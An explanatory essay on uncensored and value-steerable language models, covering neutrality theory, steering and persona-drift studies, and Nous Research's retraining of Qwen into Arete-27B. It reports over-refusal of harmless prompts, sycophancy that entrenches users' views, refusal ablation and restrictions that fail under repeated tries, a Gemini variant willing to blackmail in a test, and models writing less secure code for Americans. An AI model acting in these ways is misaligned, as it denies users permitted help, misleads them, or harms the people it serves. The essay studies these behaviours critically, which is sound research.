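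A single refusal score also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right things. On a separate biology test also called *RefusalBench*, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* similarly pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them. A developer could therefore address many of the usual complaints about refusals by making a model better at telling harmless prompts from dangerous ones, without making it answer everything.

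### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Political philosophers have long disputed whether a state can be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. John Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". By a comprehensive doctrine, he meant a person's whole outlook on life and on right and wrong. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and argues that the principles behind it also apply to AI developers.

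In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten explains that a requirement of neutrality could apply to a state's policy, the intentions behind it, or its expected effects. A permissive model does better on some of these than on others.

Neutrality of aim forbids adopting a policy to make a particular idea of the good more or less successful. The maker of a permissive model can meet this requirement. Hartford, for example, wanted every group to have its own model and wasn't trying to advance any one group. But this kind of neutrality depends on the maker's intentions. If two people published identical files, one hoping to serve everybody and the other hoping to undermine religion, only the first would be neutral. Nous Research might have some difficulty meeting the requirement, since it took pride, when announcing Hermes 4.3, in "giving the user the broadest agency in exploration", and exploration matters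 more to some ways of life than to others.

Neutrality of justification is more demanding. It forbids a policy whose fundamental reason is a judgement about the value of a particular way of life. Mill is a well-known problem case. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Charles Larmore's view that Mill's rules were neutral among ways of life but his reason for them was not, because it relied on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Defending uncensored models on the ground that adults live better when they decide everything for themselves has the same problem. Nous's argument that nobody should control AI, because the wrong people may be in charge next, is more neutral, since people with very different ways of life can share that worry.

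Under neutrality of effect, a policy must not leave some ways of life more successful than others, compared with a suitable baseline, unless other policies make up the difference. A permissive model can't meet this standard. If it writes erotica on request, it makes life easier for people who enjoy erotica and harder for parents trying to keep it out of the house. A strict model fails too. But Patten points out that almost no policy would pass, since even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive. Defenders of state neutrality usually mention this version only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. *Neutrality, Political* suggests that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact has to depend on the deeper values that make people want neutrality.

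Patten thinks neutral intentions are too easy to have. A government could establish the majority's religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with no view about whether the religion is true, and its intentions would count as neutral. He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy itself to accommodate rival ideas of the good equally. In his example, a local authority lets any group sign up to use a public field for whatever team sport the group chooses. The rule treats softball and cricket players equally, even if too few people want to play cricket to ever have a game.

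A permissive model's best claim to neutrality is that it treats opposing requests alike. If it will write a speech for legalising assisted dying, it will also write one against. Ordinary models sometimes fail this test. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech on its platforms, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests targeting countries that permit free expression and 34% of those targeting countries that restrict it.

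The Board sent its requests from Australia, which has no such restrictions, but Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when they refused to write flyers against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote flyers against Donald Trump or Charles III. The Board couldn't determine the cause and warns that models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable. Critics of repressive governments got less help than critics of free ones, and a model that wrote every flyer would remove that inequality.

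But equal willingness to answer is only part of equal treatment. A model could write both speeches on assisted dying and make one of them weak. To test for this, researchers would need to give the model matched requests and have the results graded by people who don't know which side it favours by default. Even a model that treats both sides equally on request may favour one when people don't ask for a particular side. The uncensored Qwen that Ko tested answered every question about Tiananmen but still often presented Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact.

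### Can many outlooks share a rule of permission?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility, the centre of the political spectrum is also a political position, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Critics of uncensored models can add that producing an answer is an act, which the model's maker has to justify like any other.

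This applies just as well to refusing. If every available behaviour is a position, it is no objection to permissiveness that it is one. The useful question is how far a model departs from neutrality and in which direction, and Fisher and colleagues borrow from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They list eight ways to approximate it:

- In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias.
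- Across all its answers, it can treat every user the same, reflect each user's own bias, or come with documentation of its political leanings.
- Across the whole market, developers can offer models with different biases.

User-aligned models approximate neutrality by reflecting each user's bias. Fisher and colleagues rate this approach well for usefulness, clarity and user control, but poorly for safety and fairness, and they warn that it may reinforce what people already think. They rate refusal well for safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly for usefulness and user control. They rate presenting all reasonable views, which is close to Overton pluralism, well for usefulness, fairness and user control, but poorly for safety and clarity. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they help clarify the trade-offs of each approach.

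Fisher and colleagues also tested models that were current in early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 didn't refuse 83% of 30 harmful political questions, and it took a side without saying so on about 21% of ordinary questions of political opinion. For Llama 3.3 the figures were 30% and 8%. GPT-4o refused all the harmful questions and set out several views on 99% of the ordinary ones. So the models that refused less were also less Overton-pluralistic. With so few models this could easily be a coincidence, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, though human checkers agreed with 75% of its labels. Caution also had drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues thought questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of them.

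Defenders of uncensored models can argue that permission is a second-order rule, one about how to handle disagreements over values rather than an answer to any of them. This is a better reply than claiming to have no position. Freedom of speech is a precedent, since a Catholic and an atheist who think each other badly mistaken can both support a rule that lets them both publish. *Liberal neutrality on the good* notes that some theorists see state neutrality as a generalisation of religious tolerance, and uncensored models could extend it further. SpeechMap argues along these lines that models shape the boundaries of expression when they refuse to talk about certain topics.

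Critics can reply that the rule appeals mainly to people who are already liberals. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point assumed an individualistic idea of the good, in which the best thing anyone can want is to pursue their own path unimpeded, as long as they respect other people's rights. That is a fairly accurate description of "aligned to you". In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls treated the charge of bias towards individualism as a misunderstanding he hoped to remove.

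Patten's simpler answer is to stop claiming that neutrality has neutral foundations. People often choose to be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. A country might stay out of a dispute to keep a friend, and people drafting a constitution might protect all speech equally because they think this helps the truth come out. Patten's own reason for state neutrality is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they hold. He readily admits that this is a particular value.

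If defenders of uncensored models take this route, Nagel's objection is much weaker, but they must also accept the limits that come with the value they choose. Patten says that the state has no reason to extend neutrality to outlooks that would deny other people the same opportunity. A model maker who reasons this way can justify refusing a trafficker by the same principle that supports answering nearly everyone else. The suicide exception would need a different justification.

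The comparison with free speech also has a weakness, because freedom of speech stops governments from silencing people but doesn't oblige anyone to help them write. A model that refuses withholds help, which is much less serious than punishing someone for publishing. Fisher and colleagues add that American companies have speech rights, so government rules about their models' output might violate the First Amendment. Defenders of the comparison can answer that withholding help starts to resemble censorship when a handful of companies supply the tools that most people write with. This is a reasonable point about the largest providers, but it gives much less reason to demand neutrality from a hobbyist who publishes one model among thousands.

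Value pluralists don't have to favour permissiveness. Raz thought that many incompatible ways of life are good, but that others are worthless and governments may discourage them. In his view, protecting bad options does nothing for the kind of autonomy that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle that such a pluralist could accept, under which the state stays neutral only among ideals that reason can't rank. A model built on that principle would help equally with both speeches on assisted dying and still refuse many other requests. Its makers would have to decide which ideals reason can't rank, and that is the power Hartford didn't want OpenAI to have.

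### Other people's claims

Suppose a man asks a model for fifty messages, each in a different voice, to frighten his former wife. A model that writes them serves his values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should always ask for whom a system is aligned and what is sacrificed as a result. Even a fully transparent system that performs almost perfectly can be misaligned because it serves one group to the detriment of others. By this standard, a model aligned only to the man leaves out his former wife, because LaCroix counts the interests of the people a system affects along with those of its users and makers.

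A policy of answering such requests puts the requester's freedom above her claims. Defenders can reply that the harm comes from what people do with an answer, that the law can punish them for it, and that most requests affect nobody else. This reply is strong for general knowledge that a curious person can find in a library, such as how explosives work, but weak for the fifty messages, because the man only has to send them. Leaving everything to the law also means that nobody intervenes until she has been harmed, or at least threatened.

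Refusing also ranks some people's interests above others'. A novelist might want the same fifty messages for a thriller, and a model that can't tell the two requests apart has to put somebody's interests first. The third-party objection shows that a permissive model has a built-in answer to this conflict, but not that the answer is always wrong. For most requests on contested political questions, it seems to be right.

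Communities that value restraint have a different complaint. If some neighbours of Patten's playing field want no games there on Sundays, they can sign up to use the field like everybody else, but no sport they could play would give them a quiet Sunday. Similarly, a religious community that wants less pornography in the world gains nothing from permission to generate whatever it likes.

Pluralism across models could satisfy a community that wants restraint only for its own members, since its school can use a strict model while people elsewhere use permissive ones. But a community that wants less pornography in the whole town is making a demand on other people, and no arrangement that lets them choose their own models can guarantee that. Liberal societies already expect such communities to put up with their neighbours' choices, and people who think that is unfair will find uncensored models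 unfair for the same reason.

### Does added restraint hold?

The earlier argument for starting from an unrestricted model was that both the school and the novelist can use it, because an operator can restrict it with instructions or guardrails, while nobody can make a strict model more permissive by instructing it.

The claim about strict models is only partly right. Refusal ablation can stop many strict models from refusing, provided their parameters are public and somebody has the skill to make the edit. Users of a closed model can't do this, so they depend on the company. Some losses also go beyond refusals. Dierking and colleagues found that heavily one-sided training made models worse at arguing the other side even when told to, which supports the case for starting with a less opinionated model.

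The claim about permissive models needs a direct test: researchers would give a permissive model and a strict one the same restriction, then have people try to get round it. The available evidence is less direct and not very encouraging. IFEval is a standard test of instructions that a program can check, such as putting every third word in French. Without reasoning, the largest Hermes 4 scored 84.9% on it, while three comparable open models scored between 90.4% and 91.8%. Nous built Hermes 4 14B on a model from the same family as Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but it scored 78.8%, against 92.1% for Alibaba's model. These scores are lower than one might expect from a model marketed as unusually obedient, though obeying a rule about French words is very different from declining to discuss violence with a child.

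Hermes 4 also changes its behaviour easily, which Teknium and colleagues regard as a strength. When they changed the label that chat software inserts before each of the model's turns from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 frequently took on the persona of a peer and gave fewer disclaimers. This flexibility is useful for steerable pluralism, but a restriction that is easy to add with one instruction may be just as easy to remove with another. Even switching on reasoning nearly doubled the 14B model's score on RefusalBench, so an operator who had checked the model's limits in one mode couldn't rely on them in the other. The OLMo model that Reblitz-Richardson edited is a more extreme case, since it complied with every borderline request whatever persona it had.

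Small failure rates matter because people can try again. If a restriction fails on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That might be acceptable for a company that doesn't want its customer service bot to discuss politics, but a school would probably want a more reliable restriction.

A separate filter can add protection because a user who persuades the model to comply still has to get past the filter. Fisher and colleagues describe existing filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, as a possible way to enforce political neutrality, but say that these filters have difficulty scoring political bias and setting a threshold for refusal. System prompts often handle implicit bias and coded language poorly. Outside guardrails are therefore likely to be better at blocking a recipe for methamphetamine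 than a subtly slanted history lesson.

All this protection takes money and effort, and who has to spend them depends on the starting model. If the model is permissive, the school has to write the instructions, buy the filter and test them both, while the novelist can use the model as it is. The school spends much less if the model is strict, but then the novelist has to find a way round the refusals. A large company can afford to add restraint to a permissive model, but a small congregation might not be able to.

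Even if added restraint worked perfectly, it would help only people who control a copy of the model. The school can restrict its own chatbot, but the woman in the earlier example can't add an instruction to the one her former husband uses.

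## Can users give these models values of their own, and do they?

A user can give a model values by describing them in the system prompt, training the model further, or mentioning them in conversation. Ko's four-sentence prompt made an uncensored model take a chosen side on Taiwan, but a broader outlook also has to shape answers to questions the prompt doesn't cover, and keep doing so as the conversation goes on.

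### What Nous Research saw in Hermes 4

In the Hermes 4 report, Teknium and colleagues compared how their model and several competitors answered the same unusual prompts. In adversarial role-play, DeepSeek's R1 often narrated the scene like the referee of a fantasy game, while Hermes 4 came closer to speaking as the character. When a system prompt told Hermes 4 to avoid sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery), its written reasoning included the aim of steering the conversation away from deference.

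Changing the label from "assistant" to "me" made Hermes 4 talk like a peer but affected the other models quite differently. These are all a developer's qualitative observations of its own model, and Teknium and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred. The system prompt changed along with the label, so it's hard to tell how much the label contributed. They also didn't give Hermes 4 a named value system, such as Catholic social teaching, and compare its answers with what Catholics believe. The probes are therefore better evidence about how Hermes 4 talks than about whether it can take on somebody's values.

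### Measuring how far a model moves

Kim and colleagues tested values directly, in ten ordinary models and with 32 values, duties and rights. For each value, the measurement works like this:

1. Collect 10,000 texts, have language models compare them (usually in pairs) by how strongly they support the value, and turn the comparisons into scores from −10 to +10.
2. Ask the model being tested 500 questions without any instructions about values. Then ask them again, telling it to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects the value.
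3. Have a judge model rank each answer alongside five of the scored texts. Repeat this three times with different texts.
4. Find the score for the answer that makes those rankings most likely, and subtract the score of the answer given without instructions.

The fourth step uses a standard formula for rankings. If *a* and *b* are the underlying strengths of two texts, before rescaling, the probability that the first ranks above the second is

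P(first above second) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so a text that is stronger by 2 should come out on top about 88% of the time. Suppose the five reference texts score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 for benevolence, and the judge always ranks the model's default answer between the texts at 0 and 4. Its score will be roughly 2. If the model is then told to strongly reject benevolence, and its answer lands between −4 and 0, the new score is roughly −2 and the instruction has moved the model by −4.

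Kim and colleagues use rankings because direct ratings were unreliable. When different models rated the same texts, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Rankings cut this to 29%.

Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the furthest, in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least, and the other four were in between. None of the ten is uncensored, so a model evidently doesn't need to be uncensored to be steerable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared prompts favouring government power with prompts favouring individual rights. Gemma 3 was highly steerable in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages.

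Asking a model for less of a value often worked worse than asking for more. Even when told to strongly reject benevolence, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults. Uncensoring seems most likely to help here, since a developer's training may keep models close to their defaults, but Kim and colleagues didn't test an uncensored model. They found that editing a model's activations gave less control than prompting, so owning the parameters may not help much unless the owner trains the model.

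People also have several values at once. When Kim and colleagues asked a model to express five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" dominated, and the values the model was told to reject mostly weakened without reversing. A model told to put universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first sometimes expressed less conformity than usual, even though the prompt asked for slightly more. A user who cares most about humanity but also respects convention somewhat might get a model that ignores the second value.

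An earlier test of mixed profiles gave worse results. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama and Mistral models a target profile, such as high on loyalty and low on authority, and asked them to choose the answer to a moral question that best fitted it. The models chose correctly about 50% to 55% of the time, only a little better than guessing. A Llama model with more than twenty times as many parameters did no better. The models had particular trouble with profiles that gave little weight to any of the moral concerns. These models are now old, and the right answers were based on crowd workers' rough labels, but Kim and colleagues found a similar difficulty with low targets.

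### Values or stereotypes?

An instruction can change a model's answers a lot without making them resemble the views of the people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ, because a model that invents differences there is producing stereotypes. Kim and colleagues also checked accuracy by asking three models to predict various American groups' most common answers to survey questions. Average accuracy was 51% to 57% when the models were given only the group's name, and 56% to 59% when they were also given a profile of the group's values built from 5% of the survey data.

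Political labels seem especially likely to produce caricatures. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and had them answer survey questions as those people. The simulated people mostly followed the party line instead of forming opinions issue by issue, as most real people do. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real ones. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in the real ones.

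GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, produced the most extreme results, although Bang and colleagues used it on only one survey. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans varied within their own parties less than half as much as real ones. A more advanced model therefore won't necessarily simulate people more accurately. Making the answers more random didn't help much, because the simulated people then contradicted themselves when asked the same question twice.

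Bang and colleagues did get answers closer to a real public's when they gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities, and particular issues on which the person disagreed with their party. The remaining errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people. This suggests that someone who writes only "I'm a conservative" in a system prompt may get a model that is more uniformly conservative than they are. They would probably get a closer match by also listing the issues on which they disagree with most conservatives.

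More detail doesn't always help, however. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the differences between models' answers for different countries with those in survey data. When the prompt gave only a country, the differences were 184% to 501% of their size in the surveys. When it gave a detailed personal profile, they shrank to between 14% and 59%. Part of the reason is that the study drew the profiles from a list without regard to country, so an Indian and an Argentinian could easily get similar ones. But a user with a long profile could also find that the details outweigh the culture they wanted the model to reflect.

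The groups that models represent least accurately vary by study. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found three models less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on a question about vaccines, and cites other studies in which the worst-represented groups included people over 65 and Generation Z. It also cites a comparison in which people answered "not sure" 16% of the time and simulated people only 4%, so users with no settled opinion may be among the hardest to imitate.

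According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), models trained for a particular culture consistently became less diverse as they fitted it better, because they moved towards its majority views. This is a problem for Hartford's hope that every group could have its own model. A model trained for Indonesians might suit most Indonesians but leave out the minorities who already had the least choice.

### How long the values last

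Most of these tests use a single question and answer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The models gradually fell out of character in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the user asked for ordinary help.

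The models went back to behaving as they did without a character, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default model had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character longer, but they drifted too.

Few real conversations are this long, and playing a vampire is different from holding a moral outlook. A value system has no catchphrases to lose, but it also gives the model fewer reminders of its role. Drift can occur in shorter conversations too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. If values fade in the same way, users who give a model their own values could get advice based on its default values later in the same conversation, so the default matters even to them.

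The default can drift as well. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three models moved away from their usual assistant persona during conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, but hardly moved when coding or writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found considerable drift in most of them. Adding a prompt that anchored the model in its assistant role counteracted the drift. Software could presumably remind a model of a user's values in the same way, though this experiment only tested the assistant role.

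### How many people make the choice?

There seem to be no published figures on how many users of uncensored models write a system prompt, or on how many of those prompts contain any values. People who run a model on their own computer usually don't report their settings, and download counts don't include them. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* describes an optional box in the settings where users can write instructions for the model. Free users can save up to 1,500 characters, enough for a short statement of moral outlook. OpenAI publishes data on what people discuss with ChatGPT and why, but there doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many people fill in the box.

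In August 2025, after OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's old model menu, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that daily use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took these figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch to a better model. Limits on use may explain part of the difference between the two groups, but most Plus subscribers evidently did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though they paid for access.

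When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, its *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how often people chose it when they could, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option, which is still a small share given that fans had protested loudly enough to get the model back.

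Research on defaults helps explain these numbers. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was preselected, although the effect varied widely. It tended to be stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a chatbot's default is arguably both. Picking a model from a menu is also easier than writing down one's values, which many people have never tried to do.

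Users of uncensored models may be different, since they have already made an effort to reject one default. However, someone who only wanted a model that would write violent scenes has no particular reason to write a system prompt about ethics once the refusals are gone.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?* and found that they overwhelmingly wanted to know what was in system prompts and also wanted meaningful ways to influence them. People who want this control may not use it, but the survey points to an advantage of open models. On a hosted service, the user's instructions rank below the company's, which users often can't see and which may change without notice. In July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later. Someone running a model at home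 can write the top-level instructions and keep them the same for as long as they like.

### Picking up the user's politics unasked

A model may also adapt to users who never change the settings. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers gave models a short biography of the user before asking political questions, and the answers shifted towards the politics stated in the biography. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in answers is associated with one trait after the effects of the others are set aside. For political ideology it ranged from 0.124 to 0.370 among the open-weight models, and for every other trait it was below 0.02. Loaded questions also shifted the answers, and those worded in favour of a policy moved them about three times as far as those worded against it.

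Models may make assumptions about the person asking even when a question includes no biography. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person asking would prefer. When the person had given no identity, the models named an answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. A model's apparent left-leaning default might therefore be partly a guess about who is asking. Telling the models that the questioner was a student doing homework hardly changed their answers, while a conservative cue changed them a lot.

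This could partly make up for users not customizing models themselves, since a person who mentions voting Republican may get more Republican answers without writing a system prompt. But that person hasn't chosen to get such answers, and may have wanted a second opinion.

### What happens when everyone gets an echo

Several experiments have tested how agreeable chatbots affect people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read about a conflict between people, then saw an AI answer that either affirmed the user's actions or followed the consensus of human judges. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic versions made people less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic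 chatbot in the second study endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

There is similar evidence about attitudes. According to its title, a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic AI increases "attitude extremity and overconfidence"; the study is listed in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which concerns how users judge sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that supported the user's views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that argued back. Its title suggests that after people spend time with an agreeable chatbot, dealing with other people feels like harder work. People who find conversation with others less rewarding may well hear fewer opposing views from them.

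None of these experiments used an uncensored model. A model can also follow a user's values and still disagree with the user. If someone tells a model to reason from strict honesty and then asks whether it was all right to lie to a friend, a faithful model should answer no, while a sycophantic one would excuse the lie. In principle, then, a user-aligned model could be less sycophantic than an ordinary one.

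But even perfect faithfulness doesn't show people views they don't already hold. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, fitting one person's preferences is no evidence that a system covers the disagreements in a population. Take the public that splits 60/30/10 on assisted dying, and suppose that everyone asks a model about it once:

| How the model answers | Distance of all the answers from the public's views | Users who meet a view they don't hold |
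|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority view | 0.4 | 40% |
| Gives each user their own view | 0 | 0% |
| Draws one view at the public's rates | 0 | 54% |
| Lists all three views | does not apply | 100% |

The 54% is the chance that two views drawn at random from this public differ, 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The makers of user-aligned models promise a move from the first row to the second. This move increases steerable pluralism, and the answers taken together now match the public perfectly. But the 40% of users who hold minority views no longer hear the majority's view, and only people who already hold a minority view hear it. The model gains no Overton pluralism, and loses a good deal if it used to list all three views.

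Defenders of uncensored models can reply, often correctly, that a model that lectures its users doesn't broaden their minds either. A model that refuses to discuss assisted dying would also score 0% in the last column, and one that adds "all life is precious" to a summary of Dutch law gives the reader a moral without an argument. People who feel lectured may stop reading. Someone who switches from such a model to one that shares their opinions loses very little.

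The reply is weaker for assistants that present several views, as GPT-4o did on nearly all the ordinary political questions in Fisher and colleagues' tests. Someone who switches from such a model to one that echoes their own views loses that range of views, even if they prefer the new model.

Users can also tell a model to give the best objection to their view before answering. Hermes 4's response to the anti-sycophancy prompt suggests that it might do this well, but this is another setting that users would have to find and want. Nous Research or Venice could make it the default, which would probably reach far more users, but the company would then be deciding that its users ought to hear the other side.

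## What happens when a lab gives an open model new values?

On 6 November 2026, Nous Research released Arete-27B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that it had retrained "to reinforce Western values". Nous chose the stance it wanted to change, built a test for it, and trained the model on answers it preferred. Editing out a model's refusal signal, by contrast, isn't aimed at any particular view of Taiwan or taxation, and Ko's tests showed that it can leave much of the model's stance in place.

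### How Nous retrained Qwen

Nous explains its reasons in its announcement, *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026). It says the leading labs share a "remarkably similar worldview" and have all shown political bias. People increasingly rely on AI agents to find facts and make judgements, so if the agents all share a worldview, they may all fail in the same way at once. Nous argues that open models reduce this risk because other companies can change them.

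The other reason is that some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Nous had seen Qwen refuse, deflect, or give the Communist Party's framing on sensitive topics. Nous also cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts indicated that they were working for an American organisation.

Nous trained Qwen on example answers, as in the first stage of ordinary post-training, and used no preference training. According to Razzaq (2026), writing for the news site MarkTechPost, the answers came from Inkling, an open model made by the American company Thinking Machines. Nous wanted to use an open model's answers because companies that sell closed models often restrict the use of their output to train other models. It collected 34,878 prompts on seven topics, each with one answer from Inkling and one from Qwen, and trained Qwen on the 29,236 Inkling answers that it accepted.

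In practice, "Western values" means what Inkling wrote about these topics, after Nous screened it. Nous considered NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a teacher but rejected it over what Razzaq calls a "checkered record" on China. This is slightly odd, because Nemotron did very well on Nous's own test.

The choice of teacher can also have unintended effects. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and willing to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario. They traced both habits largely to the model that had written its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the habits, while deleting the prompts did not. Arete may likewise have picked up other habits from Inkling besides its way of discussing China, and a test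 about China wouldn't reveal them.

### What the test found

The test has 803 prompts in seven categories: freedom of expression, state ideology, the state versus the free market, education, data privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. For each prompt, Nous took two to four facts from a dated English-language source, such as a statute or a news report, and noted the terms the Communist Party uses on the subject. Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, graded the answers without being told which model had written them.

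Grok gave each answer two grades. The first is a fact score from 0 to 5, which drops to 0 if the answer contradicts a single fact. An answer that states three required facts gets 4 if it omits a fourth and 0 if it denies it. The second grade records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, and Grok had to quote the phrase that does so. Nous graded a pilot of 25 prompts by hand and revised the rubric three times where Grok disagreed with the human grades.

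These are some of the results that Nous Research published:

| Model | Average fact score | Answers containing propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| **Arete-27B** | **2.98** | **0.9%** |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
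| **Qwen3.8-27B, before retraining** | **2.32** | **22%** |

The drop from 22% to 0.9% is very large, and the drop on freedom of expression was even larger, from 60% to 1%. The model remained about as capable. Its score on Hermes Bench, Nous's general test, went from 65.77% to 65.60%, and its score on a test of command-line work rose from 67% to 70%, though Nous doesn't claim credit for that rise.

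The improvement in facts was smaller. Razzaq reports that 216 of Arete's 803 answers still scored 0, down from 359. Only about seven of Arete's answers contained propaganda, so nearly all of those zeros must have another cause, such as leaving out every required fact. The retraining seems to have changed how the model frames China much more than which facts it gives. Better framing doesn't always come with more facts in other models either, since GLM 5.3 gave more of the facts than Arete did but adopted the official line far more often.

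### Who decided what to measure

Nous chose the categories, the sources, the teacher and the judge. Much of what it measured concerns facts rather than values. If a model denies that China censors the internet, correcting it is no more partisan than correcting an arithmetic error. The announcement's title arguably makes the project sound more ideological than the test is.

But the rubric also covers opinions. It counts an answer as propaganda if the answer states the facts and then endorses what the Chinese state did, or if it presents the official line as an equally valid account. This is sensible when the official line is false, but harder to justify on a question like whether a government should own the largest banks. An answer could give all the required facts and present both the case for private banks and Beijing's case for public ones as reasonable. This would be close to Overton pluralism,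 yet Grok could flag it as propaganda. The rubric also has no matching penalty for a model that adopts the American government's account as its own.

The German company Aleph Alpha instead scores answers for balance, using a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics published in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave a balanced answer in only 17% to 41% of cases. In Nous's figures, even the original Qwen avoided propaganda 78% of the time, but a model can do that by refusing to answer or saying nothing useful.

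Someone with different concerns would have picked different categories. A Chinese official might have asked about poverty reduction, public safety and non-interference in other countries, a trade unionist about the right to strike, and a Catholic bishop about marriage and assisted dying. Arete and the original Qwen might give much the same answers on many of these subjects, because Nous's training data didn't target those subjects.

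The choice of judge probably matters less, but it still matters. Ozerov (2026) compared 25 models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, and Grok 4.7 comes last in a list that appears to run from most to least pro-China. Requiring a judge to quote a phrase limits how unfair it can be, but another model might draw a different line between describing an official view and endorsing it.

### How deep the original slant lies

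Nous describes the state-aligned behaviour as "baked into the weights" and says it has dealt with "a potential root cause", but it doesn't claim to have corrected everything connected with the original viewpoint. This caution seems right, because the test leaves some behaviour unchecked. For example, none of its seven categories concerns code, so it doesn't measure whether Arete still writes less secure programs for Americans.

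Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, which rules out simple memorisation. But the training prompts covered seven topics, presumably the same seven categories that the test covers. The results therefore show that the new framing extends to new questions on familiar subjects, but the old framing may remain.

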